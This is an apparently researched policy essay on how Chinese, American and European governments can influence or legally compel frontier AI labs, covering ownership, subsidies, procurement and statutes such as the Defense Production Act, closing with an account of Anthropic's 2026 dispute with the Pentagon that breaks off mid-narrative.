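American labs have designed their ownership to keep outsiders, mainly investors, from taking control. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing created five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Two single shares give their holders control of the company. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission, and elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly own the other, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder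 vote and so normally elects the remaining three. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but their shares have no vote on general matters.

A government couldn't gain seats on Anthropic's board by buying shares. An investor who bought every share on public sale would still lose each vote unless the founders failed to agree, in which case their share would follow the public's votes. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. After that, the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as an old defence against hostile takeovers.

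Persuading the trustees wouldn't work quickly either. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they would have to replace directors and wait for the new board to overrule the managers. The board's nominating committee can also reject the trustees' choice for one of the trust's four seats and put it to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trustees choose their own successors, but outsiders couldn't check how secure the trust was as of early October because its governing agreement wasn't public. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

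Anthropic may have refused the Pentagon's terms in February simply because two of its founders were running the company and didn't want to accept them. The trust already existed, but the founders' share came with the listing in November, so the refusal shouldn't be credited to both.

Formal control can also fail when people inside the company resist it. OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

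When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation then held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, though later fundraising will have changed those figures. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the restructuring because they supervise charities. They obtained commitments that directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on safety and security questions, and that the states would get notice of major changes in governance. The two states therefore have real influence over a frontier lab without owning any of it. But the commitments are meant to hold a charity to its purpose, so they would do little to help the Pentagon and might even give OpenAI a reason to refuse it.

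Washington has started buying shares too. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive as grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a golden share in US Steel, which lets the president veto plant closures and a move of the headquarters. The US Steel share is much closer to the Chinese arrangement than the Intel stake is. The stakes Washington announced in 2025 were in suppliers and heavy industry, not frontier labs, but foreign governments have already invested in the labs through state funds. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

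An Intel-style stake in a lab would probably change little, since the government would have promised to vote with management. A US Steel-style veto could matter a lot if it covered model releases or the lab's choice of customers.

In Europe, Mistral's largest known outside shareholder after its September 2025 funding round was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, with about 11%. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, joined the same round. The announcement didn't give the size of Bpifrance's stake, and Mistral's more recent €3 billion round will have diluted the earlier investors. Nothing public suggests that Bpifrance could force a decision on Mistral's founders. Any influence it has more likely comes from being a patient investor that Mistral would like to have in its next round.

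### Party cells and former officials

A party cell is a Chinese Communist Party organisation inside a company. The party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. By the party's own count, 73% of private companies had one at the end of 2017. That figure is old and isn't specific to AI labs, but a large Chinese lab without a party cell would be unusual.

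In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses and decides major questions. Party rules give the cell in a private company the smaller job of promoting party policy and overseeing compliance with the law, but what it does in practice is harder to establish. It could be a study group that managers ignore or an office they consult before any sensitive decision, and the official count includes both without distinguishing them. The party can also discipline its members, so an executive who belongs to it risks punishment for refusing an official even when the company has broken no law.

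Personal ties probably matter as much as formal party cells. Cheng and Lim cite research finding that only five of the founders or controlling owners of China's hundred largest private companies had no formal ties to the party-state. Robin Li of Baidu and Pony Ma of Tencent have both sat in national political bodies and used their seats to lobby. Li pressed for rules that would help driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. State shareholders can also put representatives on company boards. China Mobile, a state telecoms company, owned about 12% of iFlytek, which makes speech technology and large AI models. It had a seat on iFlytek's board and another on its strategy committee.

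The founders of the newer labs look less closely tied to the party. In February 2025 The Wire China, a news outlet, listed 52 leading people in Chinese AI. WireScreen counts only seven party members among them, most of whom are officials or laboratory directors and one of whom is a chief executive.

American labs have former officials instead. Anthropic's board includes Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House. The trust that elects most of the board includes Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer at the time.

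None of these people holds a company seat on the government's behalf. They may make a lab more sympathetic to military work, and they certainly make it easier for officials to get a response from it. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon even though Fontaine was already a trustee. Labs can also influence governments through such people. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral in its early days and held shares in it while the company was lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act.

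### Computing power and subsidies

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and US export controls have made the best ones scarce in China. Chinese local governments help with computing vouchers, which give companies free or discounted time on approved machines. Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, report that in March 2025 Shenzhen gave more than forty companies a total of nearly 200 million yuan ($27 million) in vouchers for training. No single grant exceeded 10 million yuan. A Shanghai programme announced that July offers 6 billion yuan ($870 million) in computing vouchers, which can cover a qualifying company's entire rental bill, plus 3 billion yuan for using models and 1 billion for data.

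The vouchers go to fields the central government favours, such as chips, robotics and AI for science. Cheng and Lim treat such support as a form of regulation, because a company that wants the money has to work on what officials want.

The pressure could be severe for a small company, but Shenzhen's grants are trivial for a frontier lab. The average grant was under 5 million yuan, while High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, spent 1 billion yuan on chips in 2021 alone. Alibaba plans to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Shanghai's programme could make a real difference to a mid-sized lab, although other cities might replace the funding if Shanghai withdrew it. More than thirty provincial governments compete to finance AI companies, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026). A lab that offends one city government can plausibly find support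 from another, but not if the objection comes from Beijing.

The central government also has a stronger form of influence, because it decides which chips companies may buy. Lin says that it has blocked Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips that they could legally have bought, to steer them towards Huawei's. The need for computing power also helps explain how the state came to invest in DeepSeek. The lab originally avoided outside money, but by June it was in advanced talks with the national AI fund. Lin reports that DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors who could provide access to computing infrastructure over investors who only had cash. A lab that gets its computing power this way has much more to lose by refusing the state than the fund's 0.28% stake suggests.

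American labs depend just as heavily on computing power, but they get it from private companies. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year of September 2026. Several of its suppliers are now also shareholders. Zinner stresses that the suppliers' real power lies in their contracts, which set out when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner also stresses that there is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to pressure the company. Washington could still try to pressure a lab through its suppliers. A company like Amazon sells a great deal to the government and might not want to lose that business over a lab's usage policy.

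Europe offers public computing directly. Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU-backed supercomputer in Italy, for help with its first model in 2023. By October 2025 the EU had selected nineteen "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers, and the Commission had proposed a €20 billion fund for much bigger "gigafactories". Mistral, Europe's leading lab, has since been building its own capacity, so a threat to withdraw public computing time would probably worry it less than it would worry a university spin-off.

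### The state as a customer

Losing a government contract hurts a lab only in proportion to the contract's share of its income. Anthropic could do without its Pentagon contract even before its November listing raised about $117 billion after costs, so the Pentagon's bargaining power came mainly from threats to Anthropic's other business.

The Chinese state is a bigger customer, though how much bigger is unclear. Alibaba's cloud business grew 34% in the year to September 2025, and Nye and Sun attribute much of that growth to public bodies and state-affiliated companies. They don't give the state's share of sales, so their evidence doesn't show how badly losing that business would hurt Alibaba.

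Two contracts that Cheng and Lim found on a government procurement website show how hard Chinese agencies can bargain. A railway police bureau bought a facial recognition system from the company Yitu on condition that Yitu hand over all the custom-made source code and development tools and keep no copies. Huawei, which runs cloud services for Sichuan province, must return all data and destroy its own copies when the contract ends, or pay a penalty of 30% of the contract's value. Cheng and Lim argue from these contracts that Chinese companies don't get free use of government data, and the terms as written support them well. The Yitu contract also gave a police force the inner workings of a product through an ordinary purchase, without any special legal power. If a lab built a custom model on similar terms, it could no longer restrict how the police used it.

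Mistral also has work of this kind, including a framework agreement with France's armed forces ministry. For a company of its size, the French state's endorsement may be worth more than the revenue, because Mistral sells itself to other European governments as the alternative to American suppliers. It therefore has a commercial reason to agree to the French government's requests.

### Do Chinese labs comply before anyone asks?

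Nye and Sun, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argue that Chinese companies now practise "proactive alignment", adjusting to state goals before officials tell them to. In their account, older companies learned to do this from the fines on Alibaba and Didi, while the new labs were designed to do it from the start. DeepSeek took no foreign venture capital. Its parent announced a move into general AI ten months before regulators cracked down on the kind of trading that had made the parent's money, and DeepSeek published its models' weights under a very permissive licence before government policy endorsed open-source AI. After Washington restricted Zhipu's access to American technology, the company trained a model entirely on Huawei chips. Nye and Sun conclude that alignment is now these companies' main objective and that "profit follows".

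Cheng and Lim see a more collaborative relationship, in which the state is usually a minority investor and a fairly flexible regulator. Companies test driverless taxis and delivery drones in friendly cities before national rules exist, then help to write the rules. Cheng and Lim argue that this isn't necessarily autocratic. Their evidence is better documented than Nye and Sun's because it comes from contracts and company filings. But it mostly concerns older companies, the ownership data is from December 2024, and officials and companies want roughly the same thing from driverless taxis. It includes little about what happens when the security services want something that a company doesn't.

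The two papers' positions are more similar than they appear. Cheng and Lim write that companies follow state priorities out of "internalized awareness of political expectations", which is nearly the same as proactive alignment. The papers disagree mainly about motive, and nearly everything on Nye and Sun's list also has a commercial explanation. Zhipu turned to Huawei after losing access to American suppliers. Open weights helped Chinese labs win developers abroad when they couldn't match American companies' computing power. Lin attributes DeepSeek's choice of state-backed investors to a shortage of computing power rather than to political alignment.

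We can separate the explanations by looking at cases where profit and state policy conflicted. There are a few, and they don't fit Nye and Sun's stronger claim. Beijing would not have had to block purchases of American chips if companies had already given them up to please it. In December 2025 the founders of Manus, an AI agent company, sold it to Meta for $2 billion, and four months later Chinese regulators ordered the deal undone. Chinese AI companies evidently still do things the state dislikes when enough money is involved, and the state then has to resort to orders.

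## Can a government legally force a lab to work for it?

A government that fails to persuade a lab can try to order it to cooperate. China, the United States and several European countries can force companies to supply goods, hand over data or fill the state's orders before other customers'. Legislators mostly wrote these laws with trucks, steel and telephone lines in mind, so the wording fits an AI lab awkwardly.

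To compare them, suppose a defence ministry wants a model to help choose targets. The lab has trained the model to refuse, so the ministry orders the lab to retrain it without that restriction. Retraining produces a new model, so seizing the existing weights would be a separate demand.

### China's duty to cooperate

The Chinese law that most worries foreign governments is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for "necessary" help. Under article 16, officers may enter restricted premises, question people and collect files, according to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*.

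This applies whenever the agencies are doing intelligence work, even without a war or a declared emergency. Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of Chinese security policy, argued in Lawfare that the law's concept of national security could cover virtually any issue. The law promises compensation to people who lose property by helping. Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks a warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution. It's unclear whether a lab that refuses to help has obstructed them. Tanner's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, which WITA republished, points out that the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to cooperate.

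Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, reads article 7 narrowly. In his view, it states a general duty, and an agency still needs a lawful power to demand anything specific. The text partly supports this view, because article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's rights and the penalty clause mentions only obstruction. American officials read Chinese security laws much more broadly. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that these laws might compel Chinese employees of American companies to help with intelligence work.

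Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, thinks the wording matters much less than this debate implies. In 2019 he responded to a legal opinion, written for Huawei by Chinese lawyers, that Chinese law didn't oblige the company to install backdoors. Clarke argued that the party can put pressure on a company without citing article 7 or any other law, and that the company has no independent court to turn to.

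Clarke's argument is hard to dispute when the demand comes from the security services, and it implies that repealing article 7 would change very little. But statutes still have some use in China because they specify what local officials may demand and who pays, which helps when the state deals with thousands of companies at once. Domino Theory, a Taiwan-focused news site, notes that Beijing often passes national laws to standardise what local governments already do.

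Even read broadly, article 7 covers only intelligence work. A spy agency could use it to ask a lab for a model that picks names out of intercepted calls, but an army that wanted help with targeting would probably, at least formally, need another law.

Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law is narrower and clearer. It allows the police and state security agencies to collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after "strict" approval procedures, and requires companies to cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and the managers responsible face smaller fines. These fines are trivial for a frontier lab, so they can't be the main reason to comply.

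The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. That seems to include model weights as well as users' conversations. The police might therefore get a copy of the model under article 35, but the article doesn't require the lab's engineers to retrain it.

### China's defence and mobilisation laws

The Chinese military relies on other statutes. Under the National Defence Law, a company that accepts military research work or a military purchase order must deliver what the military requires. A company that never accepts such work has a vaguer duty to support national defence and give military activities "other assistance". For mobilisation, Article 51 lets the state expropriate or requisition equipment, premises and "other properties", according to China Daily's translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). The state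 must pay fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses, which presumably do not include customers a lab might lose later.

The detailed rules are in the National Defence Mobilisation Law. China's legislature adopted the law's first revision since 2010 on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The law now defines mobilisation as a response to threats to sovereignty, unity, territory, security and "development interests". The last phrase could cover a trade embargo. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank cited by Domino Theory, thinks Beijing could now invoke the law in a crisis short of war. The decision would still come from the highest levels of the state, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing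 a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026), so a general couldn't use the law against a lab on his own.

Once China declares mobilisation, the state can requisition almost any civilian equipment or premises. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) says the only exemptions are personal necessities and the assets of care institutions. A company that refuses or deliberately delays could face fines and other penalties, according to OnlineKhabar's *China’s new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*.

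Some commentary makes the revision sound more drastic than it is. Domino Theory reports that the new law adds "expropriation" to the older power of requisition, but the National Defence Law already mentioned both in 2020. Datenna says that article 7 of the new law lets the state collect data "closely related to defence mobilisation" from any Chinese entity. In the April draft, which NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026) reproduces, article 7 said only, in a single sentence, that the state would establish a system of data services for mobilisation. Either the legislature expanded the article considerably, or Datenna, which sells research on Chinese companies to foreign clients, is overstating what it allows.

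Datenna also says that the law explicitly covers AI. The provision that China Daily quotes doesn't name AI, but it refers to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields", which would naturally include it. According to Datenna, another article of the law gives specific defence duties to sectors such as telecoms, cybersecurity and military research. An AI lab isn't obviously in any of these sectors, although a company like Alibaba, with its huge cloud business, might be.

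Article 9 of China's draft mobilisation law separated the preparations that companies make in peacetime from the tasks they must complete once the state has decided to mobilise. Even so, the Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* may well be right that, as a matter of policy, China's system already treats the conversion of civilian AI to military use as "a present requirement".

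After such a decision, the state would have a fairly good legal basis for ordering a lab to retrain its model, because the law provides for mobilising military research as well as seizing property. The lab couldn't expect a court to intervene, since China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing cases against acts of state, such as those concerning national defence.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

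In the United States, the president's main power over industry comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, he can require any person he finds capable of filling a defence order to accept it and put it ahead of other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he sets. A priority order could give the Pentagon first claim on a lab's computing capacity. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so it wouldn't let the government stop an engineer from resigning.

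The government pays for what it orders, but a supplier may not charge more than it charges other customers for comparable orders. Wilfully refusing an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is negligible for a frontier lab, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

Under current law, the president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act whenever he "deems" it necessary or appropriate for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). CEPA is therefore wrong to write that the Act applies only in times of crisis. The Congressional Research Service report adds that the president must first find that the material is scarce and critical, but the statute requires that finding for controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so an order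 to one lab for one service probably wouldn't need it.

A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. American presidents declare national emergencies fairly readily and leave them in force for years, so this limit may be weaker than it looks.

The allocation power had barely been used since the Korean War, but in August 2026 the Commerce Department issued a one-year order covering scrap tungsten and "black mass", a material recovered from old batteries. Sellers must allocate all their monthly sales to US buyers and generally keep the material in the country. Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests, Contractors Face New Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the order also covers transfers between a company's own branches. A similar order might reserve part of a lab's computing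 capacity for defence, but it would still only control who gets an existing product.

Congress has to keep renewing these powers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It was part of a stopgap spending bill that became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Most of the Act will lapse within days unless Congress extends it again. It lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The law firm Haynes Boone says that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, although they can arguably keep placing orders under some existing ones.

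### An existing model or a new one?

Lawyers disagree about whether Title I of the Defense Production Act can make a company supply something it doesn't already sell. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the answer depends on which kind of restriction the government wants removed.

If the restriction is only in the usage policy, the government can argue that it wants the same model on different terms. The lab can reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted version. The Commerce Department's rules help the lab, because they let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". But the allocation power lets the president set conditions, and Rozenshtein thinks its breadth arguably favours the government.

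A restriction trained into a model is harder for the government to remove by order, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The same rules let a supplier reject an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, tells contractors that they must accept an order if they normally sell the item or service and can meet the delivery terms.

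James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, says that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the wider view that the government can make companies supply products they don't ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly, and it didn't. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also sceptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers from ambiguous laws. However, the regulation protects a lab less than it seems to, because the Commerce Department can direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. The lab would then have to argue that the statute itself doesn't authorise the order.

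The government could reasonably reply that retraining counts as developing a "critical technology item", which the Act includes in its definition of services. It could also reply that labs customise models for clients. Anthropic has built versions of Claude for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. If a lab regularly adjusts its model's refusals for the government, it can't easily claim that another adjustment is a service it doesn't perform. A lab that sells one standard model to everyone would have a better case.

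The rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A lab that keeps its strongest model for internal research could invoke this exception, though selling even limited access would weaken its argument. The Commerce Department could override this exception too.

No court has ruled on any of this for an AI model. The government apparently dropped its February threat against Anthropic within days, according to Lawfare. Rozenshtein expects a lab facing a real order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do that within days, but the lab might already have started the retraining by then.

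The government would have a stronger statute, section 4882 of Title 10, if war had begun or was imminent. PolicyRisk's *Industrial mobilization* summarises the section as covering products that a company usually makes "or could make". That wording answers Baker's objection, since a lab could make a retrained model. But the section was written for factories and refers to products and materials, so a lab might argue that retraining is a service that the section doesn't cover.

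### Surveillance directives

Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence issue directives that require communications companies to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad. A special surveillance court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures each year, but not individual targets. The company must provide the information, facilities or assistance needed to collect the communications, and must keep the collection secret. The government pays it at the prevailing rate. A company can challenge a directive in that court, but if it loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt.

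In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that must comply to include service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Civil liberties groups feared that the new wording could cover an ordinary office landlord. The Justice Department said it would use the change only for the kind of provider that had prompted it, which press reports identified as data centres. That promise doesn't bind a later administration as a statute would.

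Section 702 probably covered labs that run public chatbots even before 2024, because they process and store data for the public. The 2024 amendment makes it harder for a lab or its data-centre landlord to argue that it isn't covered. The government could therefore use section 702 to require a lab to hand over a foreign user's conversations. It couldn't require the lab to build a targeting model, because the assistance has to serve the collection of communications. It is less clear whether it could order the lab to keep conversations that the lab would normally delete. The 2024 law authorised section 702 only until April 2026, so the power depends on Congress renewing it. Surveillance that the court has already approved can continue for a time after an expiry.

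### Constitutional limits in the United States

A president can't easily act without a suitable statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Congress had given him a way to requisition property under Title II of the Defense Production Act, but his lawyers considered it too cumbersome and relied on his general powers.

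Congress let Title II expire the following year and formally repealed it in 2009, according to the U.S. Code (2023). A president who tried to seize a lab's weights today on his own authority would be claiming a power that Congress once granted and then took away. Under Justice Robert Jackson's influential opinion in *Youngstown*, presidential power is weakest when it goes against the will of Congress. The case wouldn't help a lab much if a court found that Title I authorised the order.

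If the government lawfully takes property, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so secret model weights probably qualify. The amount owed would be very hard to settle. The government would be taking a copy, so the lab could keep selling access to the original, but it might lose most of its advantage over competitors if the copy leaked.

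An owner also normally has to sue for compensation after the taking, and secrecy can defeat the suit. Morgan Lewis describes a recent case in which the US Court of Federal Claims dismissed a decade-old patent and copyright claim over geospatial intelligence systems. The court found it couldn't try the case without risking disclosing protected national security information. A lab could run into the same problem if the government had put its model to classified use.

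The First Amendment might protect a lab from the retraining order itself. A lab could argue that it expresses its values when it decides what its model will refuse, and that the government can't force it to express different ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people count as expression, although several justices questioned how far the principle goes. In 2023 the court also held that Colorado couldn't force a web designer to create wedding websites whose message she rejected.

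The government also has a good precedent in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut federal funding to universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out. The court held that the law regulated conduct rather than speech, and that schools didn't endorse the military's policies by hosting its recruiters. A targeting model that gives coordinates to officers on a classified network looks more like a tool than a publication. The lab's free-speech claim would be stronger if the government demanded changes to what a public chatbot says about politics.

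### France has the broadest power in Europe

The EU can't order a lab to work for an army. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the powers to compel a lab and the conditions for using them differ by country.

France rewrote the requisition rules in its Defence Code in 2023. The Council of Ministers can now requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to counter a "current or foreseeable" threat to the population, the territory, the institutions of the Republic or activities essential to national life. It can also do so to meet France's international defence commitments. It doesn't need a declaration of war. The state must compensate the company, and refusal is a crime punishable by prison.

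This wording fits the retraining order better than anything in the Defense Production Act, because it explicitly covers services, whether or not the company already sells them. But the code requires the measure to be proportionate and allows it only if the state has no other adequate means available in time. For an open-weights model from Mistral, the government would have to explain why its own engineers couldn't download the weights and do the work. A requisition of a closed model would be easier to justify. The lab could ask France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, for an emergency ruling, which the court normally gives within about 48 hours in urgent cases involving fundamental freedoms.

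German law gives parliament more control over these powers than French law does. The Economic Security Act allows the federal government to regulate what industry produces and delivers in an emergency, and the Federal Requisitioning Act allows authorities to demand goods and certain kinds of work in return for compensation. The most far-reaching measures generally need the Bundestag to declare a state of tension or defence, or to consent specifically to their use. Declaring a state of tension requires a two-thirds majority. In peacetime, a German minister would have much less legal power than a French one to make a lab retrain a model.

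The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets the economic affairs minister give a company binding orders to keep goods available for an emergency. The Netherlands used it on the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. It could plausibly stop a company from moving equipment abroad. The minister can act quickly, but the Act is a poor fit for a demand to retrain a model, because retraining is hard to describe as keeping a good available.

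Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue technical capability notices, which require a communications company to build or maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. A notice can also require the company to remove encryption it has applied itself. The home secretary usually issues the notice, a judicial commissioner must approve it, and the company can ask for a review. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. The government contributes to the company's costs and can seek an injunction if the company refuses to comply.

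The British power is unusual because it explicitly allows the government to require changes to a product. If a chatbot counts as a telecommunications service, which seems likely given the Act's wide definition, a notice could require its developer to make private conversations readable. The notice could not require the developer to build a better targeting system, because the change has to serve a warrant or a related surveillance power. Apple's dispute with the British government was over a notice of this kind.

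### European rights as a limit

Companies have rights against such orders, though rarely absolute ones. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property, and it requires fair compensation for anything the state takes. The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, so it might not cover a purely military requisition.

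However, states can't escape EU law simply by citing national security. In its 2020 *Privacy International* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when Britain made telecoms companies pass data to its intelligence agencies, because the rule bound the companies. EU law may not apply if a state uses its own agents and equipment, but an order to a private company to process its customers' data can be subject to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. This would help a lab resist a demand for users' conversations more than a demand to retrain a model.

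The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, applies to both. Its protection of property covers intellectual property, and a state that interferes with it needs a legal basis, a public purpose and a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. The Convention also protects companies' freedom of expression, although no court has ruled that a model's trained refusals are speech. Its ban on forced labour could help individual engineers whom France tried to requisition, but there is an exception for service in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. States may also suspend some rights in wartime. A European lab would usually argue that the order was unnecessary or excessive, and national courts tend to trust the government's judgment of what is necessary when the threat is military.

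| Power | Who can use it, and when | What the company gets | Cost of refusal | Who reviews it | Could it force retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | Intelligence agencies, for intelligence work | Compensation for lost property | Up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution, for obstruction | Mainly higher authorities | Arguably, for intelligence uses |
| China: Data Security Law, article 35 | Police and state security, for national security or criminal cases | No payment specified | Fine of up to 500,000 yuan, plus fines for managers | The authorities that approve the request | No, but it may reach the weights |
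| China: mobilisation law | The state, after deciding to mobilise | Compensation for direct losses | Fines and other penalties | No effective court review | Probably |
| US: Defense Production Act, Title I | The president or his delegates, for national defence | The contract price | Up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine | Federal courts | Disputed |
| US: Title 10, section 4882 | The president, in war or when war is imminent | A fair price | Criminal penalties | Federal courts | Possibly |
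| US: FISA section 702 | The attorney general and intelligence director, to target foreigners abroad | The prevailing rate | Contempt of court | Surveillance court | No |
| France: Defence Code | Council of Ministers, for a current or foreseeable threat | Compensation | Criminal penalties, including prison | Conseil d'État | Yes, if necessary and proportionate |
| Germany: emergency supply laws | Federal authorities, usually after a Bundestag vote for the strongest measures | Payment or compensation | Fines or prosecution | German courts | Possibly, in an emergency |
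| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | Economic affairs minister, to secure goods for an emergency | Compensation in some cases | Prosecution | Dutch courts | Probably not |
| Britain: technical capability notice | Usually the home secretary, to support surveillance | A contribution to costs | Court injunction | Judicial commissioner, then a tribunal or court | Only for surveillance |

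## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but it ended up using procurement law, which lets it exclude a supplier it considers dangerous. It relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's business partners. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) suggests that the relationship went well at first. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year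 agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for military customers, who could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy still forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials worked with those limits for about two years and recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026.

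In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

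On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet choose and attack targets reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, its main argument was that the law did not yet account for what AI can do, and it added that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The weapons argument is mostly technical, and the Pentagon could fairly answer that it tests its own weapons and doesn't need a supplier to tell it when one is ready. Testing wouldn't settle the surveillance argument, which is mostly about what a government should be allowed to do.

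Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its policy. When the dispute reached the appeals court in May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic hadn't built the weapons limit into the model. According to Courthouse News, the company's lawyer said this wasn't currently possible, because the model would need information about whether a human was involved in the decision. The model may receive the same request to identify a target whether an officer reviews the answer or a missile launches automatically.

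Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email from December to early March with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons, and Hegseth said the Pentagon wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

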